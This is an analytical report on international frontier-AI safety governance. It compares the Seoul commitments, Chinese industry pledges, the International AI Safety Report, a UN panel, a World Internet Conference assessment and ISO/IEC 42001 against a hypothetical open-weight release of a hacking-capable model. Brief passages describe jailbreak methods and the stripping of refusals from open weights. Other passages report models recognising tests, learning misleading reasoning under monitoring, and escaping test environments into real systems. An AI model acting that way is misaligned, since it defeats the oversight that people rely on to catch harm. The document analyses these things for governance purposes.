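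On some points, though, the Chinese companies promised more. The Seoul signatories did not mention open-weight models, which is surprising given that Meta was among them. The Chinese companies included a vague clause on open models, in which they acknowledged that releasing weights calls for its own safeguards. They also promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots and to share their findings with the public.

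Singer concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text directly, because the two share similar and sometimes identical language. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the Chinese pledge as an example of "imagined convergence" with Western concerns. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a pledge on AI *anquan* can be mostly about data protection. The clauses support Singer's view on procedure, since both groups promised teams, red-teaming and disclosure. The China Media Project's view is better supported on catastrophic risk, at least for the December 2024 version.

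The Chinese promises may matter more in China than their wording suggests. CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the alliance. Singer points out that the alliance's recommendations and pledge of 2019 and 2020 later became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Seoul commitments had no comparable government backing when companies signed them.

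### What the China AI Safety and Development Association changed

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris summit. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, but it has no laboratory of its own. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, with Tsinghua as its hub. Its leaders include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing. In October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget.

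The association mainly speaks for China abroad. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is close to what the Seoul signatories promised. But the new version of the industry commitments it presented in Shanghai that July contains no such thresholds.

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost unchanged. Under the sixth, companies now commit to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The change strengthens the text on misuse, but the drafters also removed the line about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which weakens it on loss of control. A new seventh commitment covers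 international cooperation, including sharing experience in assessing and reducing risks.

The translation reflects the intended audience. The Chinese introduction describes self-discipline as a key to winning society's trust, while the English version changes this to "the trust of the international community".

It is unclear which companies have accepted the July version. Elmgren and colleagues find DeepSeek's absence from it conspicuous, and Zhang and colleagues write that five companies outside the original 17 signed it. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, instead gives 22 as the number of signatories to the December 2024 text. A reader commenting on Elmgren and colleagues' article calls the July document a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. CAICT's number fits the reader's account better, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence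 that it has backed away from its promises.

### Who has kept the promises

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Comparing METR's names with the list of signatories leaves eight companies that had not:

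- Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI (China)
- IBM and Inflection AI (United States)
- Mistral (France)
- Samsung (South Korea)
- the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates)

In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues still counted twelve frameworks and eight signatories without one, so missing the deadline had not led many companies to publish late. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, but also five companies from four other countries.

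In November 2025, an indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) marked Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but the institute's next Index, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai had no published framework. Zhang and colleagues found none either, so the November entry was probably a mistake or referred to something less than a full framework. The institute also told Mistral to publish a framework, 16 months after the deadline. It did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI. The nearest Z.ai has come to keeping its promise is helping Concordia AI write a framework for open-weight models, but this does not commit the company to a threshold for its own releases.

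Publishing a framework is also easier than putting it into practice. The same indicator sheet rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own survey answer. Half a year later, the institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The Seoul signatories had promised such a procedure, which a framework needs in order to work.

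The companies with the best frameworks have trouble with the promise to stop. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, METR's policy director worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could let danger build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Anthropic did publish its reasons, as signatories are asked to do in the Seoul introduction. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. In Seoul, however, each company promised to hold back its own model whatever its competitors did. On a strict reading, some leading Western developers have retreated from the most important clause they signed.

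The largest American signatories are now legally required to do part of what they promised in Seoul. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. A growing gap between American and Chinese signatories could therefore reflect differences in law more than differences in how seriously companies take their promises.

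Apparent compliance is higher for the Chinese commitments than for the Seoul ones. CAICT reports that 18 of the 22 Chinese signatories, about four-fifths, disclosed 43 examples of their practice in July 2025, such as the structure of their safety teams, their risk baselines and their red-teaming methods. Three-fifths of the Seoul signatories had published a framework. But describing a safety team commits a company to much less than setting a threshold does. CAICT also treats checking the disclosures as a future task, so nobody outside the companies has confirmed them. A survey by Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations.

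### Opposite decisions under the same promise

The example release shows the main weakness of the Seoul text. Suppose two Chinese developers have signed it, and each has trained a model about as capable as Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on an undefended corporate network once in ten attempts.

Under one developer's framework, any complete attack without human help is intolerable. Its model has completed such an attack, and users could remove any safeguard from released weights, so the company keeps the model on its own servers. Under the other developer's framework, only attacks on well-defended systems are intolerable, a threshold close to OpenAI's Critical level. Its model falls short of that, and the company publishes the weights. The second developer has therefore permanently given the public a tool that the first considered too dangerous to release, even though both complied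 by testing their models, applying a threshold they had set beforehand and doing what they had said they would do.

The commitments still constrain the more permissive developer. The signatories promised to define thresholds in advance, so it could not run the test first and then choose a threshold to fit the score. It has to explain its choice and give examples, so outsiders can compare the two frameworks and ask why one company tolerates what the other does not. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and how well its safeguards work. For open weights, an honest assessment would have to assume that refusal training will fail. The commitments therefore add requirements that no binding Chinese rule imposes, but nobody has the authority to tell the company that its threshold is too high.

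A developer that had signed only the Chinese text, as DeepSeek and Alibaba have, would face weaker requirements. It would have to red-team the model and take "appropriate" measures before releasing the weights. It could meet the red-teaming requirement by checking for harmful answers in a chat window, without letting the model attack a network. Under the July 2025 version, a critic could argue that a capable hacking model is a case of abuse in a high-risk scenario. Even then, no test result would oblige the developer to withhold the weights.

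Yi Zeng, the Beijing researcher who later reviewed companies for the AI Safety Index, saw this problem at the start. He welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said that thresholds "need to be interoperable" across companies and countries. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the ambition of governments at the summit to go further by developing proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers before the meeting in France. France then turned the "safety summit" into an "action summit", and companies still set their own thresholds.

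CAICT has at least moved closer to the idea of a threshold. Its January 2026 report advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept and gives OpenAI's framework as an example. But it summarises the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, although the signatories specified no tests. It also leaves out the promise to stop. If Chinese companies know the commitments mainly through summaries like this one, they may underestimate how much they have left to do.

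### Why a company's own signature matters

The argument for using the Seoul commitments as a yardstick is that the companies agreed to them. They are the only text on severe risk that frontier developers in both China and the West have signed. Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework and missed the deadline, so a critic can fault it for having none without showing that Anthropic's policies suit a company in Beijing. The same criticism applies to Mistral, IBM and Samsung. Z.ai would also struggle to argue now that foreigners had imposed the commitments. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said at the time that advanced AI brought a "crucial responsibility" for safety, and Chinese specialists, including Zeng and Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse, praised the commitments publicly.

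This baseline also shows when the leading companies fall short, which leading practice cannot do because it changes when they do. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, so it has to explain why it weakened its policy. It can cite the clause about evolving approaches, but a Chinese developer can quote the promise to stop and ask what happened to it. People in both countries are more likely to take a standard seriously if the Chinese can use it to criticise American companies.

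The obvious objection is that too few Chinese companies signed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the most capable open-weight models of 2026. Judging companies only by their own promises also favors those that promise nothing. Z.ai looks worse than DeepSeek on this measure because it agreed to more, and companies that haven't signed might conclude that signing would only hurt them.

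The Chinese commitments partly fill that gap, because DeepSeek and Alibaba signed them. DeepSeek promised to tell the public about its models' potential risks and to share its research on frontier safety. If the reports that it ran unpublished tests for dangerous abilities are accurate, its silence is hard to reconcile with that pledge, and this criticism does not rely on a Western standard. But the pledge does not cover the most important decision in the example release, which is whether to publish the weights at all.

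A reasonable first step would be to ask Z.ai for the framework it promised for February 2025. Z.ai and Concordia AI have already written guidance for open-weight models. Z.ai has also published cyberattack scores for GLM-5.3, but it has not said what score would have led it to withhold the model's weights.

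## The International AI Safety Report

To choose a sensible cutoff score, Z.ai would need to know how much harm such models do and which safeguards work. Developers and governments in different countries might agree on the evidence on both questions more easily than on a cutoff. The *International AI Safety Report* is the largest attempt to collect that evidence. Governments asked for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it.

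### Who wrote it and who supports it

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and a writing team of over 30 had full control of the content. The team used evidence published before December 2025. An advisory panel commented on a draft. According to the announcement of the edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) each nominated one panel member.

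China nominated a member and the United States did not. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the report, although it had backed the first edition a year earlier.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the report's 18 industry reviewers, but no Chinese developer was. Chinese expertise came mainly from individuals. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to the writing group.

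A government can nominate an adviser to the panel without accepting the report's contents. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Britain commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A Chinese official could therefore call it a British project, but China's nomination of an adviser would count against that claim.

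### Layers of safeguards

The 2026 edition covers eight risks: crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and damage to people's ability to think and choose for themselves. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition covered. The list is still wider than a baseline limited to catastrophic risks, which would leave out unemployment.

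The International AI Safety Report recommends no particular safeguard but gives most attention to defence in depth. A developer using this approach puts several independent protections in place so that one can stop an attack another misses. Some are trained into the model, and others operate around it while people use it. Outside the company, laboratories can screen orders for dangerous DNA and hospitals can keep offline backups.

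The table sets out their findings on the main technical safeguards. The last column shows what remains once a developer publishes the weights.

| Safeguard | Main weakness | Protection left in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | Filtering errors, cost, loss of useful knowledge | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse and resist attacks | Attackers keep finding new methods | Yes, but users can remove it |
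| "Unlearning" dangerous knowledge | Often fails under further training | Yes, but often reversible |
| Filters on requests and answers | Extra computing; some attacks still pass | Only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring users | Some misuse is hard to detect | None by the developer |
| Confining an agent to a sealed environment | Prevents some useful work | Only if the user sets it up |

Layering safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 percent of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten gets through. A company that wants credit for having three layers therefore needs to test them together.

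The evidence on individual layers is mixed. One project collected more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their developers' rules. Attackers have written harmful requests in Morse code or Swahili, or split them into steps that look innocent. Many current models resist most of these methods, but people keep finding others. Companies' own figures show that hidden malicious instructions succeed less often than they used to, though still fairly often.

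Removing dangerous material from the data before training seems to give more durable protection than adding defences later. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than those later defences. Removal seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal harmful plans, but training the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning may teach it to mislead. Test results may also be unreliable, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well risk management works outside the laboratory, partly because companies report few incidents. Their findings justify using several safeguards, but do not show how much any combination reduces the chance of catastrophe.

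### What Chinese developers are recorded as doing

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The 12 frameworks they compare come from the same companies METR listed in March 2025, none of which is Chinese. They consider these frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but note that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

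The International AI Safety Report's section on risk management covers Chinese developers mainly through their open-weight models and the pledge that 17 of them signed in December 2024. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice by December 2025, but no major Chinese developer had. The record contains no Chinese company's threshold for stopping a release.

The report's February edition is also a year old. Bengio and colleagues list staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups, as one way to find problems before everyone has it. Z.ai did something similar in August 2026, when it introduced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Its framework with Concordia AI came later still. The February edition is therefore best treated as evidence about Chinese practice in 2025, and anything since then requires other sources.

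### Using a description as a yardstick

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and sets no threshold. It notes that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release, and that acceptable levels of risk may differ between regions. The report alone is therefore not enough to show that a developer has failed.

The International AI Safety Report could still help someone who already has the authority to judge safeguards. A regulator applying the "state of the art" test in the EU's AI Act, a British safety inspector and a court hearing a negligence claim all need to know what experts understood at the time. The report can show that specialists had recognised a danger and that a safeguard against it existed. The regulator or court then decides whether leaving the safeguard out was reasonable.

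This gives the report indirect influence. A treaty body could use the report's list of risks to decide which tests to discuss, without asking China to accept Anthropic's policy or the United States to accept a Chinese standard. But better evidence does not oblige a developer to take care if no law or promise already does.

The developer in the example release could also use the report to defend itself. It could point to the stronger American models on sale and cite what Bengio and colleagues call "marginal risk", the danger a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A critic could reply with the warning, in the same passage, that many small increases can add up to a large one. The evidence narrows the disagreement, but people still have to decide how much added risk to tolerate.

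The report's age is a bigger weakness. In February, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. By the following summer, models had escaped from test environments and entered real systems. This does not prove the judgement wrong, because the report defines "loss of control" as a situation in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. But a company that still relied on the February wording in December would be ignoring serious evidence. A court should therefore treat the report as the minimum a developer ought to have known, and expect the developer to have followed later findings.

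If courts begin to cite the report against companies, governments will have more reason to contest its wording or withdraw their support. Because the writers are independent, they don't have to negotiate each sentence with governments, but a government can also more easily say that it never agreed to the text.

### The United Nations panel

The UN has a newer and more widely representative body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members include two from China and two from the United States, all serving in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are co-chairs. The United Nations published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

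The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it sets no threshold. It covers far more than catastrophic risks, including elections, schools and child safety. On safeguards, the panel notes that developers define their own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification. It describes a closed-model developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient", and an open-weight developer's as "almost none".

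Its evidence on cyberattacks is also more recent. On CyberGym, the public benchmark that Z.ai and Anthropic have both used, the panel reports that the best preview models of 2026, to which developers had restricted access, succeeded on 83.1 percent of tasks, up from 22.6 percent a year earlier. Less than two months after the panel reported, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, for which it claimed 84.5 percent. The test set-ups may differ, but by the end of August anyone could download a model with an ability that the panel had described as restricted.

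At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). That is also the best argument for using such reports in court. However, Bengio leads both the panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites many of the same kinds of study, so the two are not fully independent. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

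### The World Internet Conference report

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, became the third group to publish an assessment. Two of the report's three co-leads, Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Yi Zeng, are from Beijing. Zeng also reviewed companies for the AI Safety Index. The third co-lead, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and CAICT, and from SaferAI in the West.

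In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries, including China and the United States, are to govern frontier AI. They used 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August, and stressed that the result is not a ranking. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards. Fewer than 40 percent had such arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits, about a quarter for reporting incidents, and only about a fifth for reducing risks and controlling deployment.

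These ratings apply to countries, so they do not show whether DeepSeek or Anthropic has adequate safeguards. The choice of indicators does reveal a difference in outlook, since countries earn credit for official approval or registration of models and for legally required assessments, which suits China's reliance on regulators. But Qiao and colleagues also count company commitments and transparency reports, so their measure does not simply reward state control.

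Their survey of company practice supports one of the main Western criticisms. They cite documents from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent on subjects such as platform security and ethics, but their examples of company frameworks that use capability thresholds are from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A team led from Beijing would have had good reason to include a comparable Chinese framework if it knew of one.

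### Where catastrophic risk ranks

Qiao and colleagues divide risks into five areas. They consider three the most pressing: misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids. The other two are long-term social effects and "catastrophic and existential risks." Qiao and colleagues think the latter could be severe, but that too little is known about what would trigger them.

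Their evidence helps explain this order. It includes an OECD count of incidents and hazards reported in the media, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 and passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. The count partly reflects how much journalists write about AI. More importantly, any ranking based on recorded harm will put catastrophes near the bottom until one happens.

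The International AI Safety Report focuses on dangers at the frontier, where scientific understanding is thinnest, and does not rank its eight risks by present harm. It therefore gives biological weapons and loss of control the same kind of treatment as fraud, which already happens every day. This approach is more useful for a catastrophic-risk floor, which is meant to prevent events that have not yet occurred.

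The two groups differ less on what people should do. Qiao and colleagues separate how urgent a risk is from how bad its consequences could be. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. They also urge caution in research towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance in most important fields, until it is adequately safe and controllable. On loss of control, the Beijing-led group therefore asks for more than Bengio and colleagues, who only describe the options.

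Qiao and colleagues also propose ways for countries to work together. Evaluators would agree on test conditions so that results can be compared across countries, and would report a model's raw abilities separately from the risk left after safeguards. Outsiders would check a company's promises by reviewing its records, testing how the model behaves and, eventually, using technical means such as checks built into hardware. These are proposals by scholars, and neither the Chinese government nor the companies that contributed have promised to adopt them.

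### The example release

The International AI Safety Report comes closest to giving an instruction when it discusses open-weight releases like the one in the example. It says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, open-weight developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", and that the usual tests for closed models are not enough. The developer would need to test its model's cyberattack abilities with the refusal training removed, as it would under leading practice.

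Suppose the developer tests only whether the model refuses, then publishes the weights. A criminal removes the refusals and uses the model to break into a bank. If the bank sues in a country whose law requires reasonable care, its lawyers could cite the February report as evidence that specialists already knew users can remove refusals and nobody can recall published weights. The developer could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Because a Chinese nominee had advised on the text, it could hardly claim that only its American competitors believed in the danger either.

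If the developer had run the full attack, given independent auditors access and found one success in ten attempts before publishing, the same report would help its defence on testing. But the court would have to decide from the law and other evidence whether that result should have stopped the release.

Qiao and colleagues would ask more of the developer. They propose that it set its threshold before seeing the result, release the model in phases, and record the tests, the remaining risks and who had checked them. They do not say where the threshold should be. If MiniMax were the developer, it would struggle to dismiss these steps as foreign, because two of its people are listed among the report's contributors.

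## The ISO/IEC 42001 management standard

Setting thresholds in advance, recording tests and having someone check the records are partly matters of good management. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud both hold certificates for it. It is the only candidate for an international baseline that auditors already use in both China and the West.

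### How a management-system standard works

A management-system standard describes how an organisation should run part of its business, whereas many other standards describe a product, such as how much weight a ladder must hold. Well-known management-system standards include ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the method as Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which managers decide what to do, do it, check whether it worked and fix what did not. The method applies across an organisation and does not cover the details of particular AI applications.

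ISO describes the standard's approach as "risk-based, process-oriented" and suitable for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. A hospital that buys an AI scheduling tool can therefore use the same standard as a laboratory that trains frontier models.

Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), an organisation first decides and records which of its activities the management system will cover. It must consider its surroundings, which can include the law, regulators' decisions, competitors and local "culture, traditions, values, norms and ethics". Senior managers then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

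Next, the organisation assesses its AI risks and decides how to treat them. It also carries out an impact assessment, a documented study of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. It treats the risks by choosing controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. An annex provides reference controls, but the organisation does not have to use them all. It writes a "statement of applicability" to justify each control it has included or left out.

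Once the system is running, the organisation monitors it, audits it internally and reviews the results with senior managers. If it finds an unmet requirement, it corrects the problem and tries to remove the cause.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the main AI governance standards, explains that certification by an outside body is voluntary and that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, UKAS gave its first accreditation for this standard to BSI, the British standards organisation.

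Since July 2025, certifiers have also had their own standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). Under it, they may not advise a client on AI management or risk management, or conduct its internal audits, because they would then be checking their own work. Their audit teams need technical knowledge of AI. Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent, though this does not cover product liability for harm that a client's AI causes.

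### Adoption and certificates in China and the West

SC 42, an ISO and IEC subcommittee whose members include China and the United States, prepared the standard. China adopted the text as a national standard, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), on 28 November 2024, less than a year after the original came out. The Chinese edition differs from the international one only in minor editorial changes, such as a shorter title. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant and iFLYTEK helped draft it, but DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are not among the named drafters. Like China's standard on chatbot content, the Chinese edition is officially only "recommended".

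India has adopted the standard too. Qiao and colleagues, who assess how ready countries are to govern AI, give countries credit both for taking part in SC 42 and for adopting international standards unchanged. The standard therefore has support well beyond the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, although membership of SC 42 does not show how much a country's delegates influenced the wording.

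The China Quality Certification Centre certified Alibaba Cloud to ISO/IEC 42001 on 28 August 2024 (CQC, 2024). Anthropic's certificate appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), and Anthropic lists it as a credential for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its developer interface. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001. Z.ai and MiniMax do not appear to have announced a certificate.

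A certificate may cover only part of a company. *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (AWS News, 2026) reports that the certificate of Amazon's cloud business covers four services, and that auditors found no problems in November 2025. The Norwegian certifier DNV certified the Chinese phone maker HONOR for five applications. CQC's announcement does not specify which Alibaba Cloud products the auditors examined, so readers cannot tell whether the certificate covers the training and release of Qwen models.

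A certificate is also a poor predictor of how a company scores on other assessments. Alibaba Cloud received an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index almost two years after CQC certified it, while OpenAI, which lists no certificate, had the second-highest overall score. Alibaba Cloud's certificate and its F are compatible because CQC's auditors checked whether it had a system for managing AI, while the Index's reviewers looked for public evidence that it had tested for catastrophic dangers.

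### The example release passes its audit

Suppose the developer in the example release wants a certificate before it publishes the weights. A plausible audit might go like this:

| Part of the standard | What the developer does | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Includes its open-weight models | The developer has documented the scope |
| Leadership | Adopts a policy of responsible open release and names a head of safety | Senior managers approved the policy and staff know their roles |
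| Risk assessment | Rates misuse for cyberattacks as "medium", because the model usually refuses | Staff followed the developer's written method |
| Impact assessment | Records possible harm to small companies and benefits to defenders | Competent staff completed and reviewed the assessment |
| Risk treatment | Keeps the refusal training and accepts the remaining risk | The responsible manager approved the decision |
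| Internal audit and correction | Finds that one team kept poor records | The team fixed the problem and its cause |

The developer gets its certificate and publishes the weights. The standard did not require it to test the model in a simulated attack on a corporate network. If it had run that test and the model had succeeded once in ten attempts, the developer could still have recorded the result, judged it acceptable under its own criteria and published the weights.

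The audit would have been even easier if the developer had limited the management system's scope to its hosted chatbot, because the auditor would then have had no reason to examine the open-weight release. A customer who saw only the certificate's logo on the company's website might not realize that the certificate excluded that release.

A good auditor could still challenge the developer's decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that the standard's risk assessment considers a system's degree of autonomy, so the developer must at least have recorded that its model can act autonomously. An auditor who understands open weights would also ask why the risk rating depends on refusal training that users can remove. But the developer could answer with a better argument for the same decision, and the auditor has no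 threshold to cite and no power to demand a particular test result.

The auditor would be stricter about a developer that didn't follow its own procedures. If the written procedure required a test with the refusals removed, and staff skipped it to meet a launch date, the auditor should record a nonconformity. A developer whose staff neglect demanding rules could therefore do worse in the audit than one whose staff follow weak rules.

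Suppose a criminal removes the model's refusals and uses it to attack a hospital. The standard requires the developer to look for the cause and change its process. The certifier can carry out a special audit and suspend or withdraw the certificate. These steps might improve the developer's next release, but this model's weights would already be public.

### A sound process and a safe result

Researchers who have examined the standard largely agree about this limit. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that a certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". In their example, a fictional medical company's certificate would help satisfy a German distributor but could not establish in court whether the company's AI should have ordered a particular test.

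*CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI that controls physical machines. Its method starts with the ordinary audit finding on whether the company conforms to the standard, then assesses the system's security separately. A company can therefore conform fully and still have a system with weak security. The researchers tried the method on a documented accident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

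*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes another gap, which is that the standard leaves the meaning of an unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. An auditor in California can treat the state's law on safety frameworks as one of a developer's legal obligations. China has no equivalent law, so an auditor in Hangzhou has much less to judge a developer against. Two developers could hold identical certificates even though only one had a legal duty to plan for catastrophe.

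The standard's guidance on controls does not fill the gap either. It covers nine areas: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for those affected, use of AI, and dealings with suppliers and customers. None is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, though a company could consider them under several of these areas. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, also finds that the standard has no technical classification of the ways AI can fail and no method for quantifying a system's risk.

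The word "treatment" is also a problem because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, risk treatment in ISO 31000, ISO's general risk standard, can include accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else. The paper excludes both from its definition of risk mitigation because neither makes harm less likely or less severe. A company can reasonably accept a risk to its own profits. But when a frontier developer accepts the risk that its model will help someone attack a hospital, the patients bear most of that risk, and the developer's insurance would not restore the hospital's computers.

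Like companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001, Anthropic and the other Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. But the signatories promised to publish theirs, so outsiders can object to a bad one. A certified company can keep its risk criteria confidential, in which case the public learns that an auditor was satisfied but not how much danger the company was willing to tolerate.

Certification may still improve how companies work. *CORTEX* cites research that found adopting the standard improved organisations' AI ethics practices and better prepared them for digital change. These improvements are useful, but they are not evidence that certified developers release fewer dangerous models.

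### Neutral text and working auditors

The best argument for the standard is that it is hard to dismiss as foreign. China adopted essentially the same text that Western companies use, and Alibaba Cloud helped to prepare the Chinese edition. The standard has no political content comparable to the Chinese duty to uphold socialist values or the American demand for "ideologically neutral" answers. A company in any country takes account of local law and culture when it designs its system.

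Countries could agree on ISO/IEC 42001 partly because it leaves the hardest decisions to each organisation. A standard with a cutoff score for cyberattacks would probably have taken much longer to negotiate, and China might not have adopted it unchanged. Wide acceptance of the existing standard is therefore weak evidence that China would accept a strict one.

The standard's auditors may be more useful than its text. A Western government would normally have trouble getting access to check a Chinese developer's safeguards, yet foreign certifiers already audit Chinese companies' use of AI. DNV certified HONOR, and *Issuing China's First ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2024) describes how SGS, a Swiss company, worked with OrionStar Robotics for months before certifying it. Phone applications and service robots are much less sensitive than the weights of a frontier model, so the Chinese government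 might still refuse access to the weights. But a commercial certifier would probably meet less resistance than a team from the US Commerce Department.

Chinese certificates can also be recognized abroad. Alibaba Cloud's certificate from CQC came with one from IQNET, an international network of certifiers. For older management standards, accreditation bodies in many countries, including China, accept one another's work, so a foreign customer can rely on a certificate without repeating the audit. Governments that wanted mutual checks on AI safeguards could build on these arrangements instead of creating a new inspectorate.

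Darapaneni and colleagues expect a management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001 to count as evidence of due care in a negligence case. A claimant could also use the developer's own records against it, since they might show that managers knew users could remove the model's refusals and accepted the risk. A regulator such as Britain's HSE could recognise the standard as good practice for organising safety work and still require specific safeguards drawn from other sources.

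People may read too much into a certificate. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks" and gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example. A reader might conclude that an auditor had approved the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The auditor may have confirmed that Anthropic has a functioning management system, but the standard contains no test for whether those thresholds are strict enough. Alibaba Cloud's customers could make the same mistake about Qwen.

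### What a stronger standard would need

ISO already has a more detailed document on risk, ISO/IEC 23894. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) describes it as a standard on AI risk management that deals with problems arising from AI's ability to learn from data and make its own decisions. The standard could help the developer in the example release notice risks that ordinary software does not pose. But it is guidance and does not set a level of cyberattack ability at which the developer must keep the weights private.

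European standards will be more demanding, though mostly for other kinds of AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law once the standard has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), published in May, is the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, which has been adopted as a European standard, but adoption alone does not create the presumption.

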